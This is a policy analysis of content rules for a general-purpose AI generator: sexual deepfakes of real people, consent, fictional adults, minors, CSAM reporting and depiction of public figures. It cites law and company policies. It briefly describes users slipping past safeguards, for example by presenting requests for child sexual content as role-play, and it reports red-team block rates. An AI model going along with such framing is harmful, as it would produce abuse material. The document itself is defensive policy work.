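The decisions in this table apply to a general-purpose generator that anyone can use. The legal columns give the likely reading of two new laws, one of which is on hold.

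| Request | EU ban | Minnesota's HF 1606 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a stranger from a photo into a bikini | Outside if intimate parts stay covered | Covered | Refuse |
| Put a real person in transparent clothing that shows intimate parts | Covered | Covered | Refuse |
| Show a male politician bare-chested or in shorts | Outside | Possibly covered | Allow |
| Show a clothed real person in a suggestive pose | Outside | Outside | Allow unless the pose imitates a sexual act |
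| Show a clothed real person moments before a sexual assault | Unclear | Probably outside | Refuse |
| Let a customer try on clothes in a photo | Outside if intimate parts stay covered or the customer consents | Swimwear possibly covered | Allow ordinary clothes only |
| Make a medical picture of a patient's intimate parts | Outside if the patient consents | Possibly covered | Leave to medical products |
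| Brighten an existing nude photo | Outside | Outside | Refuse |
| Draw a nude caricature of a politician | Outside | Outside | Allow |
| Make sexual audio in a known voice | Covered if it depicts sexual activity | Outside | Refuse |
| Write erotic text about a named person | Probably outside | Outside | Refuse explicit scenes |
| Make a nude of an invented adult who happens to resemble someone | Outside | Probably outside | Allow under this rule |

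The rule's most important departure from the EU's list is its ban on bikini edits. Recital 12 leaves out realistic pictures of partly naked people whose intimate parts stay covered, but a user who makes such an edit is still undressing a stranger. The misuse is well known. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to reduce women's clothing in photos to bikinis. A user who only wants to see a swimsuit on a model can ask for an image of an invented person.

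Allowing bare male chests and shorts still permits most of xAI's examples. Awkwardly, a satirist can then show a male minister in swimming trunks but can show a female minister in a bikini only in a drawing. The difference is defensible because this abuse falls mainly on women. A developer that wants equal treatment could refuse realistic swimwear edits of anyone, though this would also block some harmless jokes about men.

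Transparent clothing breaks the rule only if the finished picture shows an intimate part through the fabric, so a sheer sleeve is allowed. Reviewers can agree more easily on whether a pose imitates a sexual act than on whether it is "suggestive". A ban on "suggestive" poses would make them guess at the user's purpose again, and they would disagree about pictures of dancers and yoga teachers.

A British member of parliament sued xAI in 2026 over fake images that, according to the Minnesota brief, showed her being drugged with chloroform and prepared for sexual assault. Such an image may show no bare intimate parts and no sexual act, so a rule that covers only those would miss it. The policy should therefore name threatened sexual violence separately.

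A swimwear try-on and a bikini edit are the same operation on a photo, but a clothing shop's customer usually uploads a picture of herself. A dedicated shopping app can check this by taking the photo with the phone's camera, and it can limit the clothes to its own catalogue. A general-purpose image generator has neither safeguard, so it should offer try-ons of coats and suits but not of swimwear or underwear.

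Whether to allow medical images also depends on the setting. Recital 12 mentions anatomical simulations and mammograms, and it lets medical professionals use these systems in exceptional cases when a patient cannot consent, such as in an emergency. Hospital staff know their patients and keep records, while a public chatbot has only a picture and the user's explanation. The chatbot can still make anatomical drawings that don't depict a real person, or answer a question about a rash in an uploaded photo, because neither involves making an intimate image of the patient.

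The generator should refuse to brighten an existing nude, because the photo may be stolen. A couple who want to improve a picture of themselves can use ordinary editing software.

Nude caricature is an old form of political mockery, and a drawing does not give viewers the impression of seeing the politician's body. Drawings of sexual acts are harder to judge. A developer can allow a cartoon of a senator in bed with a lobbyist while refusing an explicit version. A lifelike face on a cartoon body is also difficult, because recital 12 counts a realistic face as realism but excludes cartoonish bodies, so the cautious choice is to refuse it.

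A cloned voice can humiliate someone just as a picture can, and recital 12 does not require the imitation to be exact. The evidence of whose voice is being imitated is usually a name in the prompt or an uploaded recording. Written erotica shows no face, voice or body and probably isn't "similar material" under the EU ban, but an explicit story about a colleague is still an effective way to harass her. For text, the rule should cover only explicit invented scenes about real people, so that users can still write about a rape trial, a politician's affair or their own experiences.

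Any invented face will resemble a real person. The system should allow an image under this rule if the request contains no name, upload or distinctive detail that points to a real person. If someone later recognises herself in the image and complains, the developer can check what the user asked for. Sexual images of invented adults need separate rules.

### Blocking more than the law forbids

Under several of these decisions, the system refuses material that the EU ban permits, because a classifier that tries to follow the exact legal line between a small bikini and nudity will wrongly allow some images and wrongly refuse others. Wrongly allowing an image is the more serious error. Megan Hurley, one of the women in Minnesota, missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt after the abuse, while a user whose swimsuit picture the system wrongly refuses loses a few minutes.

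The rule changes little when an image is meant for private use. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the image injures a person's dignity as soon as the tool makes it, even if only the user who requested it sees it. xAI maintains that creating an image and distributing it raise different state interests. A developer can leave that question to the courts, because it cannot know whether a user will keep an image private.

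A serious objection to the rule is that a few companies supply the generators most people use, so their refusals can restrict expression almost as effectively as a law, without a parliamentary vote or a right to go to court. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, supported the EU ban but insisted that it must not affect nudity that involves no real person or that the person has agreed to. Safety margins also tend to grow. A filter that first blocks images of people in bikinis may soon block images of gymnasts, and women will lose more lawful pictures of themselves than men will.

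The best compromise is to apply the extra caution only to lifelike material of identifiable people, so that it doesn't cover nude paintings, anatomy or invented adults. The developer should also write this extra caution into its policy as a separate rule. If it exists only as a classifier setting, nobody outside the company can object to it, and staff may forget why they chose it.

### What counts as consent

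The EU's definition of consent has several parts, and each excludes something users may offer as proof. Consent is not freely given if an employer or a partner has pressured the person. It is specific only if it covers this picture, so an actor who agreed to a nude scene in a film has not agreed to an AI version of another scene. For consent to be informed, the person must know what the picture will show and should know who will receive it. Consent must also be unambiguous and explicit, so neither silence nor a past relationship counts.

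Yokota adds that people who make a photograph public have not consented to its use in a sexual image. This matters because many users will have taken the photo from a public profile. A face swap may need consent from two people, the one whose face appears and the one whose body does. EU data protection law also lets people withdraw consent, so a service has to be able to stop using the material when they do.

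### Why a tick-box proves little

A checkbox that says "I have this person's permission" would show only that the user had clicked it, since the person in the picture takes no part. The man in the Minnesota case had been the best friend of one victim's husband for 20 years. He would probably have ticked the box, and if a reviewer had asked how he knew that victim, his answer would have been reassuring.

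Even this weak step is often missing. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota lawmakers that in one study fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent at all. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann write that apps advertising sexualised images of real people usually do not verify consent. A tick-box has some value after misuse is discovered, because a user's false claim of consent gives the developer a clear reason to close the account.

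Proper verification has to involve the depicted person. The service could send her a link, ask her to show her face to a camera, and check that it matches the upload. It would also need to check her age, probably with an identity document, and show her exactly what the user had requested. She could then agree or refuse, and the service would store proof of her answer and ask her again for each new picture.

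Verifying consent would itself create a privacy risk, because the service would hold facial data, identity documents and a record of who had agreed to which intimate picture. A thief who stole that database could blackmail everyone in it. The process would also exclude adults without suitable documents, and it could not detect whether a violent partner had forced someone to agree.

A business that specialises in consensual adult material may decide that verification is worthwhile. A general product gains little from it, and a single error can harm someone badly and lead to a large fine. Most general products therefore make no exception for consent. According to the Minnesota brief, xAI told the court that it prohibits users from "nudifying real persons", a phrase that includes people who have consented.

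The rule disadvantages some adults. Using a camera instead, as Minnesota suggests, doesn't help a woman who wants to see how she might look after breast surgery, or an artist who makes surreal nude self-portraits. They need a specialised service, and even that could be unlawful in Minnesota if HF 1606 returns.

A developer that bans sexual images of real people even when they consent should leave the words "without consent" out of its public rule. Otherwise users will reasonably assume that consent matters and try to prove they have it. With no exception for consent, reviewers need to check only identity, realism and sexual content.

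### Why fame is no exception

Public figures have to accept more comment and mockery than private individuals, but that doesn't justify making lifelike sexual images of them, because a fake nude humiliates the person and offers very little criticism.

Fame also makes people more likely to become targets. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used Google to search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They searched between 26 and 30 September 2026 and did not download any images. They found results for 50 members, 46 of them women. That is about one in six of the Parliament's women and, by implication, fewer than one in 100 of its men.

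The figure of 50 needs care, because it combines very different kinds of result:

| What the search found | Members affected |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page with the member's name and portrait or biography, linking to AI generation tools | 22 |
| An active page under the member's name, raw material, or a request for images in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content was no longer findable | 37 |
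| A search result from a website that had been shut down or seized | 26 |

One member can appear in several rows, so the numbers add up to more than 50. All eight members in live manipulated images were women, about one in 35 of the women in the Parliament. For the 37 members in the fourth row, the sexual image may never have existed, since some websites use politicians' names only to attract visitors from search engines. The audit could also have missed many images, because it did not cover private chats or websites outside its list. The audit is strong evidence that this trade targets female politicians, but a less reliable measure of how many fake images exist.

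Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that found such images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of whom were women. Part of the imbalance was once technical. The developers of DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, had trained it only on images of women, so it could not produce images of men. Shultz and colleagues found targets in all the major party groups they examined, and they attribute the pattern mainly to misogyny. They also cite research by the organisation HateAid, which found that 22 per cent of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work. That figure covers all digital violence, not only fake nudes.

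The gateway pages put a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudification app, so developers should expect users to upload official portraits. A setting that permits satire of public figures must not switch off the check for nudity.

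## Sexual content about fictional adults, and the rule on minors

Sexual content about fictional adults violates nobody's consent, so the rule on real people does not settle whether to allow it. Developers can still refuse to produce a nude of an invented woman or an explicit story about two made-up characters, and OpenAI and Google refuse most such requests. Every developer must refuse sexual content about anyone under 18, so a product that allows sexual images of adults has to judge the age of every figure it draws.

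### What companies allow

OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026 contain no general ban on sexual material about adults. They prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, sexualising anyone under 18 and exposing minors to sexual content. An adult who asks for a love scene between two invented adults breaks none of these rules.

ChatGPT may still decline to write the scene in full, because the Model Spec restricts erotica outside contexts such as art, science and news. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write it without the explicit detail. This is a sensible compromise, but it seems inconsistent with the exception for art, since a short story is art too. A user on OpenAI's forum complained about the mismatch in *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* and asked how ChatGPT defines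 erotica.

Google's rules are stricter on paper. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars users from making sexually explicit content, such as pornography. A 2024 version of its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* excludes erotic content and depictions of sexual assault from the chatbot's answers. By contrast, TechSpot describes xAI's Grok as famous for its "Spicy" mode and less strict guardrails.

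| Text | Sexual material about invented adults | Media | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies, November 2026 | No general ban; sexual violence barred | All services | Case by case, for approved partners |
| OpenAI Model Spec, October 2025 | No erotica by default | Text, audio, visual | Science, history, news, art and similar contexts |
| Google's general policy | Explicit content barred | All generative AI tools the policy covers | Google "may make exceptions" for education, documentary, science or art |
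| Gemini app guidelines, 2024 | Pornography and erotic content barred | The chatbot's output | Google weighs the context |

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI has considered a looser rule since it published the first Model Spec in May 2024. Joanne Jang, who helped write the Spec, said at the time that sexuality and nudity mattered in some users' creative work, but she ruled out deepfakes. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, a company spokesperson said OpenAI did not intend to generate AI pornography.

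In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "erotica for verified adults", due that December. In his post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it worse for users without such problems. Altman insisted that the new mode would not be a porn generator, but heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* points out that he did not explain how far "erotica" would go.

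OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI's own explanations were milder. During one delay, a spokesperson told Axios that other work mattered to more users and that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product.

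The plan had no new date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the existing restrictions still applied to erotic requests. The October 2025 announcement has therefore not changed what an adult can generate with ChatGPT.

### Reasons to allow it

Adults in most democracies may lawfully read erotic novels and buy pornography, so a developer needs a reason to refuse to help them make their own. The reasons for the rule on real people do not apply, because a fictional character cannot lose a job or be blackmailed. Much serious fiction also contains sex, and a writing tool that refuses to write sex scenes is of limited use to novelists.

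A ban also doesn't stop demand. The forum post *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* notes that people were already having sexual conversations with ChatGPT and ignoring the on-screen warnings. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) describes demand for erotic AI material as booming, though hard to track. Some users whom a careful company turns away will presumably go to a less careful one.

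There is also a commercial reason, though the evidence for it is mixed. In *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025), an expert on dating chatbots predicted that erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money". But heise online's account of the reversal suggests the mode would have added little to OpenAI's business.

### Reasons to refuse it

A model that can make a convincing nude of an invented woman has most of the capability required to make one of a real woman, so only safeguards prevent users from making the second kind of image. Axios reports that in the Grok scandal, users could still make sexual images of real people without their consent after xAI had issued a fix. This shows how badly a permissive product can fail, but it doesn't prove that permissiveness was the cause, since xAI's safeguards might have been too weak under any policy.

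OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives more precise evidence from tests of its image generator with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For violent prompts, one of the two new models produced a harmless picture 83.1 per cent of the time. For sexual prompts, it did so only 10.4 per cent of the time, while the safety system blocked 89.1 per cent and let 0.52 per cent through. (The percentages fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, so the last figure is probably a single picture.) Protection against sexual images thus comes almost entirely from blocking. If OpenAI permitted nudes of invented adults, the same checks would have to let most nudes pass and stop only those of real people or children, which is much harder than recognising nudity.

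Developers also have trouble testing whether they could allow adult nudes safely. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that creating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even for a safety test. A company can directly check whether its product refuses all nudes, but not whether a product that allows adult nudes would ever generate one of a child.

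These arguments are much weaker for text. An explicit story about invented adults cannot be turned into a photograph of a colleague, and the rule on real people already covers explicit stories about them. The remaining risks are harm to minors and users' unhealthy attachment to a sexual chatbot. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times reporting both concerns. OpenAI's wish for more research suggests that nobody yet knows how serious the attachment problem is.

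App stores and payment companies can restrict sexual material too. For a general product, this risk outweighs the gain from allowing such material, because removal from an app store would cut off every user, including the great majority who use the product for other things.

### Checking the user's age

Any plan to offer erotica to adults depends on knowing who is an adult. A developer can estimate a user's age from how they use the product, or ask for proof such as an identity document. OpenAI has been introducing age prediction worldwide since January 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a stricter version without romantic language.

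Axios puts the error rate of OpenAI's age-prediction system at more than 10 per cent at the time of the March decision, but does not separate adults mistaken for children from children mistaken for adults. An annoyed adult can offer proof of age, while a child who passes as an adult has no reason to complain. If the system mistook one in ten of a million teenage users for adults, 100,000 children would have access to the erotica.

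A stricter version for teenagers can still fail to protect them. Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Identity documents are more reliable than age prediction, but they don't prove that the person typing is the one who opened the account. They also carry the same privacy risk as checks on consent. A developer that offers explicit text should therefore require proof of age only from users who request explicit text, and keep the result of the check instead of the document.

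### A separate decision for each medium

The risks of text and images differ so much that one rule for all sexual content would be either too strict for text or too loose for images. The defaults below suit a general-purpose product that anyone can use.

| Medium | Main risk | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Minors; attachment | Allow love scenes without explicit detail; allow explicit scenes only to adults who have proved their age |
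| Still images | Nudes of real people; figures who look like children | Allow non-sexual nudes that look like paintings or drawings; refuse lifelike nudes and all sexual acts |
| Video | The same as for images | Refuse nudity and sexual acts |
| Voice | Imitation of a real person; attachment | Treat as text, but only in voices that the developer supplies |

The rule on real people allows a lifelike nude of an invented adult. This table prohibits it for other reasons, and the policy should keep the two rules separate so that a company can change one without weakening the other. A specialised adult service might well decide differently about images, but it would need far better checks on age, identity and consent than a general product has.

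Adults who want lifelike erotic pictures and artists who work with photographic nudes lose the most under these defaults. Their loss is real, but it is easier to justify while developers cannot show that their systems reliably distinguish invented adults from real people and children.

### The rule on minors

The rule on minors can be short: the product never produces sexual content about anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18. Fiction, artistic style, claimed consent and the user's purpose make no difference. The EU's ban on AI systems for child sexual abuse material likewise has no exception for consent.

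The corresponding rule in OpenAI's Model Spec applies to real and fictional minors, and to material the user supplies. A user may ask ChatGPT to translate an erotic passage about adults, but not one about a child. The Spec gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither an outside developer nor a user can switch it off.

A child cannot give valid consent to sexual material, and neither can a parent on the child's behalf. Fiction is the harder case because a story about an invented child has no direct victim, but an exception for fiction would be easy to abuse. OpenAI reports that some users have presented requests for sexual content about children as stories or role-play, in some cases while uploading actual abuse material. Lifelike images pose a further danger because police may spend time searching for a child who does not exist instead of helping a real one.

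The rule restricts serious literature, because a novelist writing about abuse may have good reasons for an explicit passage and will not get it. The loss is limited, because the model can still write about abuse without explicit passages. Under the Spec, when a user asks for a sexual story about a school pupil and a teacher, the model should refuse but offer a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

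### When the age is unclear

Most requests do not give an age, so the policy has to list the signs reviewers should look for. In text, they can look for a stated age, a school year or a description of a childlike body. In a picture, they should judge how old the finished figure looks. One sign of a minor is enough to block sexual content. A claim that the character is 25 does not change this if the figure looks 14, because anyone could otherwise avoid the rule by typing an adult age.

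The rule on minors also covers drawings. The realism test that permits a nude caricature of a politician does not apply, and a cartoon figure who looks like a child counts as a child.

If reviewers are unsure whether a character is an adult, they should block the request, because a wrong approval may produce material that is illegal to possess. A wrong refusal only slightly inconveniences an adult user, who can ask for a character who is plainly middle-aged. It doesn't affect real adults who look young, since the policy already excludes sexual images of real people.

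A reviewer who cites "doubt" about a character's age should be able to point to something in the request or the output that suggests a minor. If nothing does, the reviewer should treat the character as an adult. The couple on the train have no stated age, and treating every such character as a possible child would block any love story that doesn't state its characters' ages.

### Reporting

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, though it does not require them to search for it. Developers in other countries need to find out which authority receives such reports in their country.

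Besides removing the material, OpenAI reports uploads and requests to NCMEC and bans the accounts. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI notifies that company and lets it ban the user. A company that repeatedly fails to act loses its own access. Any company that builds on someone else's model should therefore have its own procedure, and a named person responsible for it, before it launches.

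Since November 2026 OpenAI has also used a more gradual response to attempts to find abusive material. ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation, pauses access for 24 hours and points the user to specialist help. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account or report the user to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI presumably hopes that some people will accept help before they harm a child. This approach should not replace a report when someone has uploaded or tried to make the material.

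Software alone should not decide whom to report. When the AI company fal tested OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images, its reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That is useful, but more than a quarter of the flags were unconfirmed, and a mistaken report could bring the police to the home of a parent who had uploaded a bath-time photo. Wherever the law and the volume of cases allow, a trained person should look at a flagged image before the company reports it. Other staff should have no access to the image.

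### Exceptions for medicine, education, art and news

A ban on sexual content needs exceptions, or it will block breast cancer leaflets and lessons on contraception. The usual wording makes the exception depend on purpose. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers models for medical developers, bans sexually explicit content but exempts content "created for scientific, educational, documentary, or artistic purposes". This exception may work among medical companies, but reviewers of a public chatbot cannot check a user's purpose.

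Google's general policy avoids this problem by leaving exceptions to the company, which "may" grant them. This prevents users from abusing an exception by claiming it, but leaves them unable to predict whether Google will grant one.

A better method is to define each exception by what the output contains. In an example from the Model Spec, a user asks in plain words what happens during intercourse, and the model explains the biology. The model doesn't need to check whether the user is a student, a nurse or merely curious, because the answer is harmless in every case.

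| Field | Allowed for anyone | Not covered by the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Labelled drawings of anatomy; answers about symptoms | Lifelike nudes in a sexual pose |
| Sex education | Factual text and diagrams about sex, contraception and consent | An explicit scene told as a lesson |
| Art history | Discussion of nude and erotic works; a new nude in a classical style without a sexual act | A sexual act "in the style of" a famous painter |
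| News and history | A factual account of a trial or an abuse scandal | A graphic reconstruction of the assault |

Users don't have to explain why they want an image to qualify for any of these exceptions. Adding "for a medical textbook" doesn't affect a request, because the reviewer looks only at the result. Some professionals will need more than the table permits, such as a surgeon who wants lifelike pictures for training. The developer can serve them through a contract with the hospital. OpenAI's usage policies already allow such exceptions, but only for an approved partner, use and set of conditions.

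For minors the exception is much narrower, and no exception should ever permit a sexual image of a child. OpenAI allows the model to discuss the sexual abuse of children factually and without graphic detail, including when someone describes what happened to them. A filter that blocked every mention of abuse would also block a 14-year-old asking for help. Teenagers also need factual answers about puberty and contraception. Such answers, like a plain textbook diagram of puberty, are not sexual content under the rule.

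## Which real people may be depicted: private individuals, public figures and face swaps

The rules on sexual content do not cover non-sexual images of real people, such as a minister giving a speech or a neighbour riding a horse. Developers have tried three defaults for these images: blocking real people altogether, allowing public figures until they object, and allowing a person's likeness only after that person has agreed.

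### Blocking real people

Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated in June 2026, contains one of the plainest bans. People who sell pictures through Adobe Stock, the company's library of licensed images, may not put the name of a real known person in the prompt, title or keywords of AI-generated work. The policy does not apply to other users of Adobe's generators. Adobe may accept an ordinary photo or illustration that refers to a real person as editorial material, but it makes no such exception for AI-generated pictures.

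The ban makes sense for a picture library. A buyer may use a stock picture in an advertisement years later, and neither the buyer nor Adobe can easily ask the person in it for permission. Contributors know exactly what to avoid, and most buyers are content with a picture of nobody in particular.

A general-purpose generator would lose much more under such a ban, including editorial cartoons and illustrations for history lessons. Names also don't reliably identify people. Adobe gives "Emily Johnson" as an example of a forbidden name, but many people share it, and a filter for it would also block a novelist's invented character. A ban on names also doesn't protect a person whose photo someone uploads. To do that, the developer would have to reject uploads with realistic faces too, as OpenAI did in 2022, and then users could not edit their own holiday photos.

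### Allowing public figures unless they opt out

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Unlike the DALL·E models, it would depict adult public figures by default, but they could opt out, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI still sought to block lifelike images of public figures under 18, and its rules on violence, hate and erotic content still applied. It expected the change to help education, history, satire and political speech.

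Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the decision that week. She wanted the rules to apply equally to everyone and did not want OpenAI to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'". Jang therefore preferred a list that let anyone the model could depict decide whether to allow it. She also argued that developers notice the harm a picture might do but overlook the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents. She thought small everyday benefits should not have to be justified against a hypothetical worst case.

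Willison welcomed the change, because OpenAI's earlier dominance had in effect imposed San Francisco's values on the whole world. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* is more sceptical. It suggests that political pressure in the United States also played a part, as did competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on images. Both may well have done, but Jang's argument could still be right.

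She is right that fame has no natural threshold. A company that kept its own list of important people would need one for every country. But an opt-out puts the burden on the person depicted, who has to know that the generator exists, find the form and repeat the process with every other developer. Even politicians, who have staff to handle this, may not opt out. About two weeks after the launch, UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, remarked that Australian politicians apparently either had decided not to opt out or did not know that they could.

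A shared register could save people from applying to each company separately. In June 2026 the actors Javier Bardem and Cate Blanchett launched one to protect artists' identities, according to Euronews' *Javier Bardem and Cate Blanchett launch anti-AI website* (2026). Such a register helps only if developers agree to consult it.

Another gap in Jang's solution is that it suits people the model can draw from a name alone, but users can upload a photo of anyone. A reader commenting on her post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance offered its form only to "public figures", which brought back the distinction Jang had wanted to avoid.

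Letting a president opt out on the same terms as a singer would also let the president stop the product from making any cartoon of them. A developer should therefore not let people who hold or seek public office opt out of drawn caricature.

### Meta's opt-out for Instagram users

Meta extended the opt-out approach to ordinary people in July 2026 and dropped it after three days. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, Meta had switched the feature on for all public accounts and did not notify the people depicted. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database,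 adds that withdrawing consent did not remove pictures users had already made.

Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* reports that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The talent agency CAA went further and demanded "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's name, image or voice (quoted in Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature and admitted it had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

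The objection to the feature was sound, though three days of protest do not show how many people it harmed. Someone with a public account has agreed to let strangers look at her photos, which is very different from agreeing to appear in new ones. Without a notification, she would probably never have learned that there was a feature to opt out of.

### Allowing a likeness only after opt-in

An opt-in rule leaves the decision to the person depicted, who has the most at stake, and it protects unknown people as well as famous ones. OpenAI chose this default for the Sora app, which used its video generator Sora 2. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app at launch blocked videos of real people except users who had consented through a feature called "cameo", and it restricted uploads that showed a lifelike person.

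OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters". Under the rules in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people chose who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete every video of them, including other users' drafts. They could also choose a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

In October 2025, the actor Bryan Cranston took a complaint about Sora to SAG-AFTRA. In response, OpenAI promised everyone the right to determine "how and whether they can be simulated" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

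Even real consent may cover more than a person expected. The journalist Katie Notopoulos chose the setting that let anyone use her likeness, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's other videos convinced her that the one of her was fetish content. Willison, in *Sora might have a ’pervert’ problem on its hands*, doubts that any classifier could recognise every fetish. The default should limit permission to a few chosen friends, because that would protect people better.

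In March 2026 OpenAI also allowed users to make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had agreed. Such a declaration is no better proof of consent than a ticked box. OpenAI partly made up for this by restricting these videos more than those made through the characters feature. It is a good principle for any developer to allow less when the evidence of consent is weaker.

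The main drawback of an opt-in rule is that it protects politicians from mockery, because few of them would agree to be mocked. Sora blocked depictions of public figures who had not joined through its characters feature, so it was almost useless for political satire about living people.

OpenAI shut the Sora app in April 2026 because it wanted to narrow its focus and needed the computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure is therefore not evidence against the opt-in. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the date when outside developers lose access.

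### Dead public figures in Sora

Sora's opt-in did not cover the dead. Within three weeks of launch, users had made lifelike videos of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. making racist remarks, stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police, KUOW reports. Fortune (2025) also mentions videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers.

King's estate complained, and on 16 October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of him. It acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, as quoted by CP24 (2025). Estates and other authorised representatives could now ask OpenAI to exclude a dead person. This opt-out only helped dead people who had somebody to act for them, whereas living people could be depicted only if they opted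 in. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, criticises OpenAI for leaving dead celebrities open to such use in the first place.

The estates have a good case when a picture is realistic and insulting, because the dead person's children can see it. Their case is weaker against a museum that wants to reconstruct a historic speech. Giving families full control would let them decide how others may portray history, and some of their interest is commercial. In the dispute over Sora, talent agencies asked for payment as well as consent, and United Talent Agency demanded "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" (MPR News, 2025).

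A workable compromise is to let close relatives or an estate opt out of lifelike invented scenes for 70 years after a public figure's death, while still allowing drawings. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but 70 years is familiar from European copyright law, and a reviewer can check a date of death much more easily than whether any close relatives are alive. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his family could object until 2038, while nobody could object on behalf of Napoleon. The developer should also refuse degrading lifelike scenes of the recently dead without waiting for a complaint, since a grieving family is unlikely to be thinking about opting out.

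### The position in late 2026

| Product | Living public figures | Private individuals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock, AI-generated work | Names barred | Not covered unless "known" | In force |
| OpenAI's image generator | Opt-out from March 2025; consent now required if a likeness could confuse authenticity | Consent required if a likeness could confuse authenticity | In force |
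| Sora app | Opt-in | Opt-in; photo uploads from March 2026 if the user declared consent | Closed in April 2026 |
| Meta's Instagram tagging | Opt-out for adults | Opt-out for adults | Withdrawn in July 2026 |
| Luma AI's platform | Consent for uploads | Consent for uploads | In force |

Luma AI's *Content Policy*, from April 2026, covers a platform that animates uploaded photos. Its rules for features that make people in a picture hug or kiss allow users to depict only themselves and people who have agreed. Few other policies mention these harmless-looking effects, although a video of a colleague kissing the user could cause the colleague serious trouble.

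OpenAI's current usage policies do not distinguish between public figures and private individuals. Read literally, they require a president's consent for any lifelike picture of the president that people might mistake for a real photo. They also do not mention the opt-out form. A user who knew only the March 2025 announcement would expect more freedom than the November 2026 rules give.

Companies have largely settled on requiring consent for private individuals, but how to treat public figures is still in dispute. On 30 November 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other British actors demanded urgent action against AI deepfakes, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*. An opt-in default suits private individuals because strangers have no need to depict them, while public figures are better suited to an opt-out, since requiring their permission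 would end most comment on them.

### Who counts as a public figure

Combining the two defaults means that someone has to draw the line Jang hoped to avoid. The test should not depend on whether a reviewer happens to have heard of the person. An adult can count as a public figure if at least one of these is true:

- The person holds, has held or is seeking a public office with power over other people.
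- Strangers widely know the person for their work or public life, and independent news outlets have covered them repeatedly.
- The person has chosen to take part in a public controversy. In this case they are a public figure only in pictures about that controversy.

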